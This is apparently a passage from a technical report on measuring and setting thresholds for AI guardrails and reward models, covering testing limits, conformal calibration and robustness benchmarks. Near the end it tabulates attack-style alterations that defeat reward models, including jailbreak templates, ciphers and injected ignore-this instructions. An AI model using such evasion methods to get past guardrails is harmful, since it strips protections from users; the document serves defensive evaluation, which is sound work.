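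Those 275 million miles assume that no one dies. If self-driving cars caused deaths at the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Showing that they were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, even with a 20% chance of missing a real improvement. Safety gets harder to prove as the cars improve, because deaths become rarer. More common events require much less driving. Showing that the cars cause reported injuries no more often than human drivers do would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or about two months.

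Evidence of safety accumulates faster when more cars are driving. In *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Kalra (2016) notes that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks the miles that would take 100 cars more than 12 years. But those cars would be on public roads before anyone had established that they were safe. A popular chatbot could gather evidence on a larger scale, since in the worked example it receives 900,000 harmful requests every 90 days.

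A guardrail's failures are hard to notice. Police and hospitals record fatal crashes, but a harmful answer that gets through looks to the operator like any other accepted answer. With 100 misses among nearly 10 million accepted requests, about 1 in 100,000 is a miss, so reviewers who read 1,000 random accepted items a day would find one about every 100 days. To find misses faster, an operator would have to search where they are more likely, such as in accounts the guardrail has blocked several times, but would then no longer have a random sample for estimating the overall rate.

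### Why testing can't establish the lowest rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether any amount of testing could establish the failure rates expected of aviation software. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour flight would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. The first failure would take about 114,000 years to appear with 10 copies on test, and about 114 years with 10,000 copies.

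They then considered whether engineers could test less by tracking how quickly a program improves as they fix its faults. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But each remaining fault is harder to find than the last, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. Guardrail developers who repeatedly attack and retrain their models can expect the same diminishing returns on random tests, even if the early rounds bring large gains.

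Running several separately written programs and taking a vote greatly reduces failures if the programs fail independently. If three programs each fail once in a million inputs, for example, two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli argue that nobody can justify assuming independence, because confirming that joint failures are this rare takes as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. The same objection applies to a vendor that multiplies the miss rates of two filters.

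Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion from probability theory. Suppose a rational observer has no prior knowledge of a program's failure rate and sees it run for a time t₀ without failing. The observer should then put the chance that it survives a further time *t* at t₀ / (t₀ + t), which is one half when *t* equals t₀. A guardrail that has blocked 900,000 harmful requests without a miss therefore has only an even chance of blocking all of the next 900,000, which in the worked example is three months of traffic. To be much more confident, the observer needs evidence other than the tests, such as knowledge of how the developers built the program.

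Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence research laboratory, warns in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* against giving up on measurement altogether. Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

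Guardrail failure rates are easier to measure than those of flight-control software in one respect. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion target needs only about 1.3 years of testing. An operator can likewise run 900,000 requests through a reward model in parallel, without waiting for users to send them. But testers also have to know the right answer for each input, which Butler and Finelli point out often takes much longer than running the program. If a person spends one minute confirming that each test item is harmful, 900,000 items take 15,000 hours, or about eight working years.

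### What these methods assume

Butler and Finelli say that software is either correct or incorrect "with respect to its specification". An autopilot's engineers can write down what it should do at a given height and speed. Preference data contain no such specification, only the choices of annotators who don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier judgements.

Disagreement about labels limits how low a failure rate testers can measure. If reviewers mislabel 1% of the 900,000 items in a test, about 9,000 labels will be wrong, while testers are looking for a handful of real misses. Reviewers can recheck every item that the guardrail passed, but this removes only the errors that made a correct decision look like a miss. An operator can do better by replacing "harmful" with a narrow written rule, as the Sparrow team did for its rule model. The test then measures compliance with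 the rule, but someone still has to judge whether the rule covers the harm that matters.

The 3/p rule also assumes that test items come from the operational profile, the mix of inputs the system receives in real use. Kalra and Paddock could reasonably treat future driving as similar to past driving, although they warn that human drivers are improving, which changes the standard of comparison. The same approach works for unusual inputs to a guardrail if the operator samples real traffic and repeats the test as the traffic changes.

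Random tests can't predict how often a guardrail will fail on adversarial inputs. A guardrail that has passed 900,000 random tests may still miss every harmful input written in a certain style, and an attacker who finds that style can use it for every attack.

The FAA exempts emergency evacuation equipment from its usual probability targets because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate how likely each scenario is. It requires particular design features or specific demonstrations of reliability instead. This is a useful precedent for guardrails, whose range of inputs is also unknowable, because aviation regulators otherwise strongly favor numerical targets. The comparison isn't exact, because guardrails, unlike evacuation equipment, face attackers who search for their weak points.

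### Measuring the cost of an attack

Security engineers have always worked against opponents who choose their inputs, and they can still compare designs. The American testing company UL rates safes by how long skilled testers with tools take to get in. A TL-30 safe has withstood these testers for 30 minutes. A buyer can use the rating to judge whether a guard will arrive in time, even though it doesn't measure how many burglars there are.

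Car makers have separate standards for unusual conditions and deliberate attacks. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a car's automation meets conditions it can't handle, including reasonably foreseeable misuse. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers attacks and offers a way to rate their feasibility by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment they need. A guardrail's operator could make the same distinction, with a miss rate for ordinary and unusual requests and an estimate of the effort and resources an attack would need.

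A guardrail with a modest miss rate can still slow an attacker if the operator closes accounts after repeated blocks. By the repeated-attempts formula, an attacker with a 1% chance per attempt needs 100 attempts on average, which a program can make in minutes for very little money. Suppose the operator closes an account after five blocked requests. Each account then has about a 5% chance of producing a success, so the attacker needs about 20 accounts. If opening an account requires a phone number or a payment card, this takes time and leaves a trail. The policy can also close ordinary users' accounts. Someone who sends 500 harmless requests a month to a guardrail with a 1% false-reject rate can expect five blocks, enough to lose the account.

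This reply is strong, but it gives a weaker assurance than a failure rate does. The effort an attack takes can drop suddenly when somebody publishes a method, and automation makes skilled attempts easier each year. Every burglar also has to put in the effort that a safe's rating describes, whereas the second person to use a published jailbreak needs almost none. An assessor should therefore ask how much effort testers spent, what they knew about the guardrail, and when they did the work.

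### Proof for small networks and against perfect guardrails

Mathematical proof could in principle avoid both problems, since it covers every input in a stated range without sampling. Researchers have done this for some small neural networks, including those in an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. This version uses 45 networks to choose between five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong left or right turn. Each network has 300 internal units and takes five numbers describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft.

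*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can prove statements about such a network. One rule it checked was that the network advises a strong right turn if another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. The program searches for any combination of inputs within the stated ranges that breaks the rule. It either finds one, which engineers can examine, or proves that none exists, in which case even an attacker who controlled all five inputs could not break the rule within those ranges.

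A reward model is much larger, with billions of adjustable values rather than a few hundred units, but the main obstacle is that nobody can define "a request for help with fraud" as a range of inputs to a language model, the way engineers can define "close and approaching from the left" as a range of distances and angles. Faster computers wouldn't solve this. Researchers might prove narrower properties, for instance that replacing certain words with listed synonyms never changes a decision, but such a proof would help only against attackers who stick to the listed synonyms.

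Other researchers have tried to prove that perfect guardrails can't exist. The best-known attempt is *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026), a paper in *IEEE Security & Privacy* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It argues that every finite set of guardrails has some prompt that defeats it, as Help Net Security reports in *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. The argument, which Vassilev (2025) set out in an earlier version, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the 1931 result that no finite set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics.

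It treats a guardrail as a "checker", which takes a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only valid proofs. The steps are:

1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text.
2. Choose a number n and consider the statement "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n". Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so this is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
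3. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some x, and then outputs x. Apart from the digits of n, the program has a fixed length, so it is shorter than n when n is large.
4. If the search succeeded, a program shorter than n would have output a prompt that no such program can output. The checker can therefore never accept a proof of the statement, even where it is true.

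Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy appears to go further than the proof. The checker can't verify a statement about the length of the shortest program that generates a prompt, but a guardrail doesn't need to know that length to block the prompt. For example, a guardrail that blocks everything has no false accepts. The search in step 3 also assumes a procedure for listing the forbidden prompts, which is close to the ability in dispute.

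The version for real systems, where prompts have a maximum length, is also difficult because the search program has to include the checker. A checker the size of GopherCite's reward model, with 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each, takes up about 112 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens, at four characters per token, is about 32 million bits, and a program never needs to be much longer than the text it outputs. Unless the checker can be compressed enormously, the search program is longer than any value of n that would make the statement true, and step 4 no longer produces a contradiction.

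*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* proves that if a language model can produce any text, a guard that makes no errors exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether any given text breaks the policy. An algorithm can do this for a list of banned phrases, but none can for a policy against computer programs that would do something harmful when run, so every guard for that policy misjudges infinitely many texts. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a similar theorem for guardrails between an AI agent and a computer, and adds that no finite blacklist can block every dangerous program.

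None of these results establishes how often a guardrail will fail, because a guard could misjudge infinitely many texts that nobody ever sends. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* describes a guard that uses a finite list of texts covering nearly everything the model produces in practice. The guard passes the permitted texts on the list and blocks everything else. It has no false accepts, and a long enough list makes its false-reject rate as low as the operator likes. Nobody could label such a list for a chatbot, but the example shows that the theorem sets no minimum error rate. If outputs have a maximum length, an error-free guard also exists in principle, though the proof gives no practical way to build one.

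These papers do rule out a general promise that a guardrail will never fail. Purchasers should therefore be wary of contracts that require a system to "never" produce harmful content, where harm depends on meaning or effect. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* recommends setting a tolerated error rate instead, for a stated use and adversary. It also notes that a ban can still be enforced exactly when an AI agent can do damage only through specified actions, such as deleting a file. In that case, a monitor that observes every action and can stop it will enforce the ban without interpreting the text that led up to the action.

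Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed inference. The proof gives no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders can still make one hard to find. According to Help Net Security, Vassilev recommends constant attack testing, updates after each discovery and plans for rapid recovery, until "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources".

### Aviation and automotive guidance on machine learning

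Regulators in older safety-critical fields have begun to adapt their methods to machine learning, but they haven't claimed that testing alone can show that a system meets the failure rates those fields require. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, which covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. Under a process EASA calls learning assurance, developers have to define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data cover those conditions, and check that performance carries over to new data. Because some uncertainty about the model's behaviour may remain, EASA also asks for measures elsewhere in the system to reduce the risk.

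The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed once in service, from "learning" systems, which keep changing. It proposes starting with lower-risk uses and gaining experience before moving to higher-risk ones. For cars, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the existing safety standards to components that use AI. It calls for developers to provide a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, with evidence about the data and the model's design, tests and behaviour in use.

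A guardrail's developers can copy much of this. They can state which languages, topics and lengths of text the reward model is meant to handle, show how many examples they have of each, and keep a record of what happens in use. Operating conditions are harder to define for a guardrail than for an aircraft, because a chatbot's users can type anything and an operator that rejects every input outside the stated range will block many harmless ones.

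A fixed model is also easier to assess than one that changes, but an operator has to update a guardrail after someone finds a way past it. Each retraining produces a new model, and the 900,000 clean results apply only to the old one. The operator can rerun the same items without labelling them again, but they are no longer an independent test if developers used them to guide the retraining. A builder who expects frequent updates therefore needs new labelled test items for each release, and should set a target that the number of items can support. If each release is tested on 3,000 new harmful items, a perfect result can only show that the miss rate is below about 1 in 1,000.

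## Turning a preference score into a decision to allow or block

To meet a target miss rate, an operator has to choose the score at which the guardrail starts blocking. A preference reward model has no natural threshold, because its scores for different prompts may not be on the same scale.

### Why a score of 3 can be good or bad

Because the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on score differences, training can leave all the scores for one prompt too high or too low by a constant, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose a reward model gives these scores:

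| Question | Acceptable answer | Unacceptable answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to remove a wine stain | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| How to get into a locked car | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The model ranks both pairs correctly, with a loss of 0.13 on each. But any threshold that passes the acceptable answer about the stain also passes the unacceptable one about the car. If both car scores were 2 points lower, a threshold of 2 would separate the acceptable answers from the unacceptable ones. Both versions have the same training loss and ranking accuracy, so a developer can't use either figure to tell which version they have.

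A real reward model is one network that scores every prompt, so similar prompts probably get similar constants. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked at how consistent the scores are in practice. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public helpfulness comparisons, scored 100 answers to each of 10 random test prompts, and compared each answer's score with its rank among the 100. They call a score "calibrated" if it equals the share of other answers that the answer beats. On most prompts the scores were far from calibrated, and the size of the deviation varied by prompt. The team shows this in a scatter plot but doesn't summarize it in a single number.

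This result is suggestive, but it comes from one reward model and 10 prompts. Training doesn't make a score equal a rank, so some deviation was almost certain. The variation between prompts matters more for a guardrail, because rescaling the scores the same way for every prompt can't remove it. Some of that variation may reflect real differences in quality, since a language model can consistently answer one prompt well and another badly.

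### Comparing an answer with other answers to the same prompt

Balashankar and colleagues replace the score with a rank. For each prompt, they have the original language model write 100 reference answers, then calculate the share of these that a new answer outscores, counting ties as half. The result lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the reward model's ordering. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change it.

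By the team's error formula, the share estimated from 100 reference answers is within about 0.14 of the true one at 95% confidence, and getting within 0.01 would take more than 18,000 answers. The team could prepare its reference answers in advance because it used them for training, on a known set of prompts. A live guardrail faces new prompts, so it would have to generate 100 extra answers for each prompt.

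A larger problem is that rank doesn't measure whether an answer is acceptable. When the reference answers come from the same language model that serves users, the scores of its answers to any prompt are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore block about a fifth of the answers to any question, whether it is about wine stains or nerve gas. If all 100 answers about nerve gas were harmful, the highest-ranked one would still score close to 1.

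An operator could instead compare each answer with one fixed reply, such as a polite refusal. Subtracting the refusal's score cancels the constant, and a positive result means people would probably prefer the answer to the refusal. If the reward model was trained on helpfulness, however, the answer may score higher because it gives complete instructions for something dangerous.

### Using labels to fix the zero

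In the cost model that Dai and colleagues built for Safe RLHF, the loss terms for harmful and harmless labels set the boundary between the two classes at zero. If a harmful answer has a cost of 2 and a harmless one a cost of −1, the comparison loss is 0.05 and the two label losses total 0.44. Adding 3 to both costs leaves the comparison loss unchanged but raises the total label loss to 2.13, mainly because the harmless answer is now on the wrong side of zero. Because each label applies to a single answer, the labels also put answers to different prompts on a common scale.

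A fixed threshold of zero can still misclassify answers. Dai and colleagues trained a cost model in each of three rounds. On held-out data, the first model put 95.6% of answers on the correct side of zero, the second 84.5%, and the third 85.9%. From the second round on, researchers added prompts written to expose the language model's weaknesses, which may have made the test harder. Given two answers, the three models correctly identified the more harmful one 74% to 76% of the time. Better training might not raise that figure much, because crowdworkers agreed with each other on safety only 66.5% of the time.

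*Certifiable Safe RLHF* drops the comparisons and trains its cost model on labels alone, so the cost model is what this report calls a safety classifier. Dai and colleagues had tried using a classifier's output as the cost signal when training a language model, and found that it improved harmlessness much less than their combined design. That is a good reason to keep the comparisons when the cost model is used to train a language model, but a guardrail that only has to separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones may not need them.

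### Rare harm and wrongful blocks

Accuracy on a test set can give a misleading picture of live use, where harmful requests are much rarer. Consider the service from earlier, with 10 million requests a day, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose its guardrail catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
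| Harmless requests | 99,900 | 9,890,100 | 9,990,000 |
| Total | 109,400 | 9,890,600 | 10,000,000 |

Only about 9% of the guardrail's blocks in live traffic are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the figure would be 99%. Catching every harmful request would raise the live figure only to 9.1%. Cutting the share of harmless requests blocked from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 49%, and reaching 90% would require blocking only about 1 in 9,500 harmless requests.

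Whether a 9% figure is acceptable depends on what a block does. It may be fine if the system runs a slower check on blocked requests, which are only about 1% of traffic, but it is a poor basis for closing accounts or reporting users. Having people review every block would also be expensive, since at one minute each, 109,400 blocks would take about 228 people working eight-hour days.

The chance of harm implied by a cost score also depends on how common harmful answers are. A cost of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance of harm only when the mix of answers is like the one in training. On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, annotators judged 53% of the original language model's answers harmful. If half the training answers were harmful but only 1 in 1,000 live answers is, a cost of 2 implies about a 0.7% chance of harm.

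An operator can use this to place the threshold. If letting a harmful answer through is *k* times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the operator should block when the odds of harm are above 1 to *k*. With the mixes just given, this means blocking when

C > ln(999 / k)

The threshold is about 2.3 if a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrongful block, and about −2.3 if it is 10,000 times as bad. A threshold of zero is right only if a miss is about 1,000 times as bad. The calculation relies on accurate probabilities from the cost model and on live harmful answers resembling those in training, so the operator should check the threshold against labelled examples.

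### Setting the threshold on labelled examples

With enough labelled examples, an operator can set a threshold without assuming the score's probabilities are accurate. They collect harmful items that the developers didn't use for training, try different thresholds, and keep the most lenient one that meets the target miss rate. But a threshold chosen for doing well on those items will tend to do slightly worse on new ones.

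Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a correction for this. For a guardrail tested on *n* harmful items with a target miss rate α, their rule is to choose the most lenient threshold for which

(number of misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 counts the next item as a miss. With 1,000 harmful items and a 1% target, the threshold can let through at most 9 of them, compared with 10 under the uncorrected rule. If there are too few items to meet the target even with no misses, the rule uses the strictest setting, which for a guardrail means blocking everything. A 1% target needs at least 99 harmful items, and a target of 1 in 300,000 needs at least 299,999.

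The rule guarantees that the chance of missing the next harmful item is at most α. This guarantee holds for any score, however badly scaled, but a poor score will force a threshold that also blocks many harmless items. It requires the labelled items and the next one to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Random draws from the same unchanging traffic meet this condition.

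The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples the operator might have drawn, so any particular threshold can do worse. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues set thresholds for a model that marks polyps in medical images, aiming to miss at most 10% of the polyp area. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so it must have been above 10% on many splits. For the guardrail with 1,000 harmful items and 9 permitted misses, the true miss rate would be above 1% about 46% of the time. An operator who wants 95% confidence that it is below 1% can permit only 4 misses.

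Random sampling is also expensive. If 1 in 1,000 live requests is harmful, finding 1,000 harmful ones means labelling about a million requests. Most operators will be tempted to use a public test set or examples written by their own testers, which are much cheaper. The guarantee then covers new examples from the same source, but may not hold for requests from live users.

An operator who sets different target miss rates for different harms can apply the rule separately to each category and use the strictest threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the expected miss rate in every category within its target. The category with the strictest threshold then determines how many harmless requests the guardrail blocks, so an operator who can tell the categories apart in live use may prefer a separate threshold for each.

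The method also needs a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. A miss rate meets this condition when the guardrail only allows or blocks, because a stricter threshold can't let through an item that a looser one stopped. But the miss rate can rise when the system filters several candidates and returns the most helpful one that passes. Suppose the most helpful candidate is harmless and has a harm score of −1, while the next most helpful is harmful but mistakenly scored −3. Lowering the maximum allowed score from 0 to −2 blocks the harmless candidate, so the system returns the harmful one.

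Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this property the real loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever the target. They work around this by counting an item as a miss at a given threshold if it would be a miss at that threshold or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the system very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that lack the property.

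### When the inputs change

The guarantee weakens quickly when live inputs differ from the calibration examples. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the limit on the miss rate is then α plus the sum of the total variation distances between each calibration example's source and the live item's source. This distance is the largest difference between the two sources in the probability of any event. With 1,000 examples and a distance of only 0.0001 for each, a 1% limit on the miss rate rises to 11%, though the real rate may be far lower.

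An operator who knows how the mix of requests has changed can correct for it by reweighting the calibration examples. If French requests were 1% of the harmful calibration examples and are now 10% of harmful live requests, each French example should count about ten times as much as before, and each of the others slightly less. Unlabelled live traffic can be enough to estimate these weights if the same text would still get the same label. Weighting can't help with a kind of request that is missing from the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover deliberate changes to an input by counting the worst result over a set of changes fixed in advance, but an attacker can use a change outside the set.

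Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, measured what a change of inputs does to a threshold. Their task was answering multiple-choice science questions. The language model answered only when its uncertainty was below a threshold, which the team set so that at most 10% of the answers given should be wrong. They then changed the format of the prompt for one model, Qwen3-4B, and tried both the old threshold and a new one set on examples in the new format:

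| Prompt format | Wrong answers, old threshold | Wrong answers, new threshold | Questions answered, old threshold | Questions answered, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.3% | 7.3% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67.4% | 36.0% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the error rate to twice the permitted level, while formal wording barely changed it. This would have been hard to predict without labelled examples in each format. The share of questions answered was also misleading, because with the old threshold it fell from 87% to 67% under the reasoning format, which would look like extra caution to anyone who wasn't checking the answers.

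Changing the mix of questions was similarly harmful, even though every question was of a familiar kind. The team calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set that was half hard questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. Using a separate threshold for each difficulty level cut both figures to zero. A third model, Gemma-3-4B, improved only from 15% to 11%, because its uncertainty scores separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

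The same mechanism applies to a guardrail, because its threshold is also fitted to one mix of inputs. The percentages don't transfer to a harm filter, since these experiments concern wrong answers to exam questions and the scores came from the language models themselves. LeVine and colleagues tested reward models for the same weakness, using translated and perturbed text. An operator should treat a new system prompt or a new version of the language model as a reason to recalibrate, because either one changes the answers that the reward model scores. An operator also needs to monitor live traffic to detect unplanned changes.

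Recalibrating takes a fair number of correct labels. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B to a new set of questions, 25 labelled examples were too few to justify answering any of them at the 10% target. The model could answer 28% of questions with 50 examples and 70% with 500. Wrong labels made the system withhold answers unnecessarily, because right answers marked as wrong used up the permitted errors. Corrupting 10% of the labels cut the share of questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 9%. For a guardrail with a 1% miss target, even a few harmless items mislabelled as harmful could force a much stricter threshold.

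### Training the language model to avoid borderline answers

A developer can also reduce errors around the threshold by changing the answers. The obvious approach is to train the language model so that the filter blocks it less often. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that this tends to produce answers just on the allowed side of the threshold, where small errors in the score flip the decision. Their alternative, Boundary Guidance, rewards the language model for staying away from the threshold on either side:

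reward = u + |t − 0.5|

Here u is a reward model's helpfulness score, and t is the probability of harm according to a safety classifier that blocks answers at 0.5. An answer with a t of 0.02 or 0.98 earns a bonus of 0.48, while one at 0.55 earns 0.05. A clearly harmful answer can earn a large bonus because the classifier should block it before the user sees it.

The argument for this assumes that a higher score means a higher chance of harm. At a well-placed threshold, blocking and allowing are equally valuable to the operator. As the score rises above the threshold, the value of blocking rises or stays the same, while the value of allowing falls or stays the same. The reverse holds as the score falls below the threshold. The better of the two choices is therefore worth least at the threshold.

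Ball and Haupt trained four language models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreak attempts and the rest ordinary instructions and harmful questions. They used Llama Guard 2 as the filter and had GPT-4.1 judge the output of the whole system, counting a blocked answer as harmless and unhelpful.

| Language model | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
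| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 0.17 | +0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.19 | 0.04 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.07 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.05 (not significant) |

These gains are useful, and they are more convincing because the judge was separate from the filter. But some variants did badly. Without the helpfulness score, the smallest model learned to refuse almost everything. With a smaller classifier, ShieldGemma-2B, the 7B model's harmfulness fell from 0.46 to 0.11, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.99 to 2.10.

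In another variant, Ball and Haupt rewarded answers to harmful prompts for being more openly harmful, expecting the filter to catch them more easily. Harmfulness rose for three of the four models and nearly doubled for the largest, from 0.14 to 0.27. The language models refused less often, and the filter missed some of what they wrote instead. A developer who relies on the filter this way gives up the language model's own refusals as a second safeguard.

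Boundary Guidance can't correct a classifier that is confidently wrong. A harmful answer with a t of 0.02 gets the same bonus as a harmless one, and Ball and Haupt acknowledge that training could therefore make such answers more common. They tested on jailbreak attempts drawn from the same collection as the training prompts, so their tests don't measure how the method would perform against an attacker looking for these errors.

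The method also needs a meaningful threshold before training begins, and a preference reward model doesn't have one. Moving the threshold after training may achieve little. The trained 14B model's answers to jailbreak prompts all scored below 0.1 or above 0.9, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would produce the same decisions. An operator who found the miss rate too high would probably have to improve the classifier.

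## Testing a reward model on unusual inputs

An operator can look for weaknesses before release by taking inputs whose correct judgement is known, changing them in ways that should not affect that judgement, and checking whether the reward model still gets them right.

### How the test works

Testers start with answers that people have already labelled, or pairs of answers that people have compared. They then alter the answers in ways that should not change the correct judgement, such as adding spelling mistakes, translating or paraphrasing. A harmful answer with a few typos is still harmful, so its original label still applies. This lets testers make thousands of new items without paying for new judgements. Someone still has to read a sample of the altered items, because a clumsy translation can turn a good answer into a bad one.

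Testers should change the prompt alone, then the answer alone, then both, to find out which change causes a failure. An operator has some control over the answers, which come from its own language model, and almost none over what users type.

A test needs at least three measurements. Accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. Reversals are pairs whose ranking flips after a change to the input. Suppose a model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and a change makes 10 correct rankings wrong and 10 wrong rankings correct. Accuracy is still 80%, but 20 rankings have flipped. For a guardrail with a threshold, a reversal is instead a switch between allowing and blocking. Calibration measures whether the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

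### An early baseline from translated summaries

LeVine and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2023 on a small public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. The task was to pick the better of two summaries of a text. The prompts and summaries were in English, like the model's training data, and the team used translation software to put the prompts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The figures for translated text are averages over the three languages:

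| Prompt | Answers | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers lowered accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. Guessing would give 50%, so the 6.6-point fall removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance.

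Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The model's confidence in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability it gives to the answer it scores higher. LeVine and colleagues sorted the pairs into ten groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |accuracy − confidence|

where N is the total number of pairs, n is the number in a group, and the sum runs over the groups. For example, suppose a model is 90% confident on 60 of 100 pairs but gets only 75% of them right, and is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 60% of those right. The first group is off by 15 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

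Measured by expected calibration error (ECE), the reward model was already poorly calibrated on English text, and its calibration was worse on translated answers. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so the team also plotted confidence and accuracy separately. For these plots they inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control how unusual the text became.

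When a few words in the answers were scrambled, accuracy fell quickly but confidence barely moved, so the model was overconfident. With heavier scrambling, confidence also fell and came to match accuracy, and the model was better calibrated on the most garbled answers than on normal ones. This is only limited reassurance, since a model that gave 50% confidence to every pair and was right half the time would have an expected calibration error of zero.

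Confidence is therefore most misleading when answers are only slightly unusual, which is probably the most common case in real use. The translated answers behaved much like answers with about 15% of their words scrambled. LeVine and colleagues suggest that this is because the model had been trained on many languages before its reward training, so foreign text resembled its earlier training data. An operator who sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would miss many errors of this kind.

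Unusual prompts had little effect. Even when the prompts were completely random words, accuracy and confidence fell less than the team expected. The model may have judged the summaries partly on how well they read, regardless of the text they were meant to summarize. That would be a weakness in a guardrail, because an answer such as "yes, you can mix those" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question.

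The study covers one small model and one task, and translation errors may explain some of the drop. The team also warns that random scrambling doesn't represent any real change in inputs, and that the original preference may no longer be correct once most of the words are wrong. (They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores alone, with modest success.)

### Twenty-eight changes that shouldn't matter

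Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *reWordBench*. They made 28 kinds of changes to RewardBench, a widely used public test with 2,985 prompts, each paired with a better and a worse answer. Some changes follow a fixed template, such as adding spaces around punctuation. Others imitate natural noise, including typing errors, paraphrases and speech-to-text mistakes. Each of the rest targets one subject, for example by changing the layout of answers to maths problems or putting a harmful request in a published jailbreak template.

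The team tested seven reward models that were among the best on RewardBench in December 2024, three language models trained to compare two answers, and GPT-4o. The table gives the change in ranking accuracy across these 11 models for a selection of the alterations:

| Alteration | Change in accuracy, in points | Lowest accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | −2 to −1 | 69% |
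| One word deleted | −4 to +1 | 76% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | −16 to −7 | 65% |
| Letters replaced with look-alike characters | −39 to −9 | 51% |
| Better answer copied into the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | −43 to −2 | 44% |
| Prompt encoded in a simple cipher | −73 to −7 | 19% |
| Maths answer layouts swapped | −23 to +1 | 53% |
| Misleading comments added to code | −86 to −30 | 10% |
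| Jailbreak template (the most damaging of four) | −82 to +8 | 8% |

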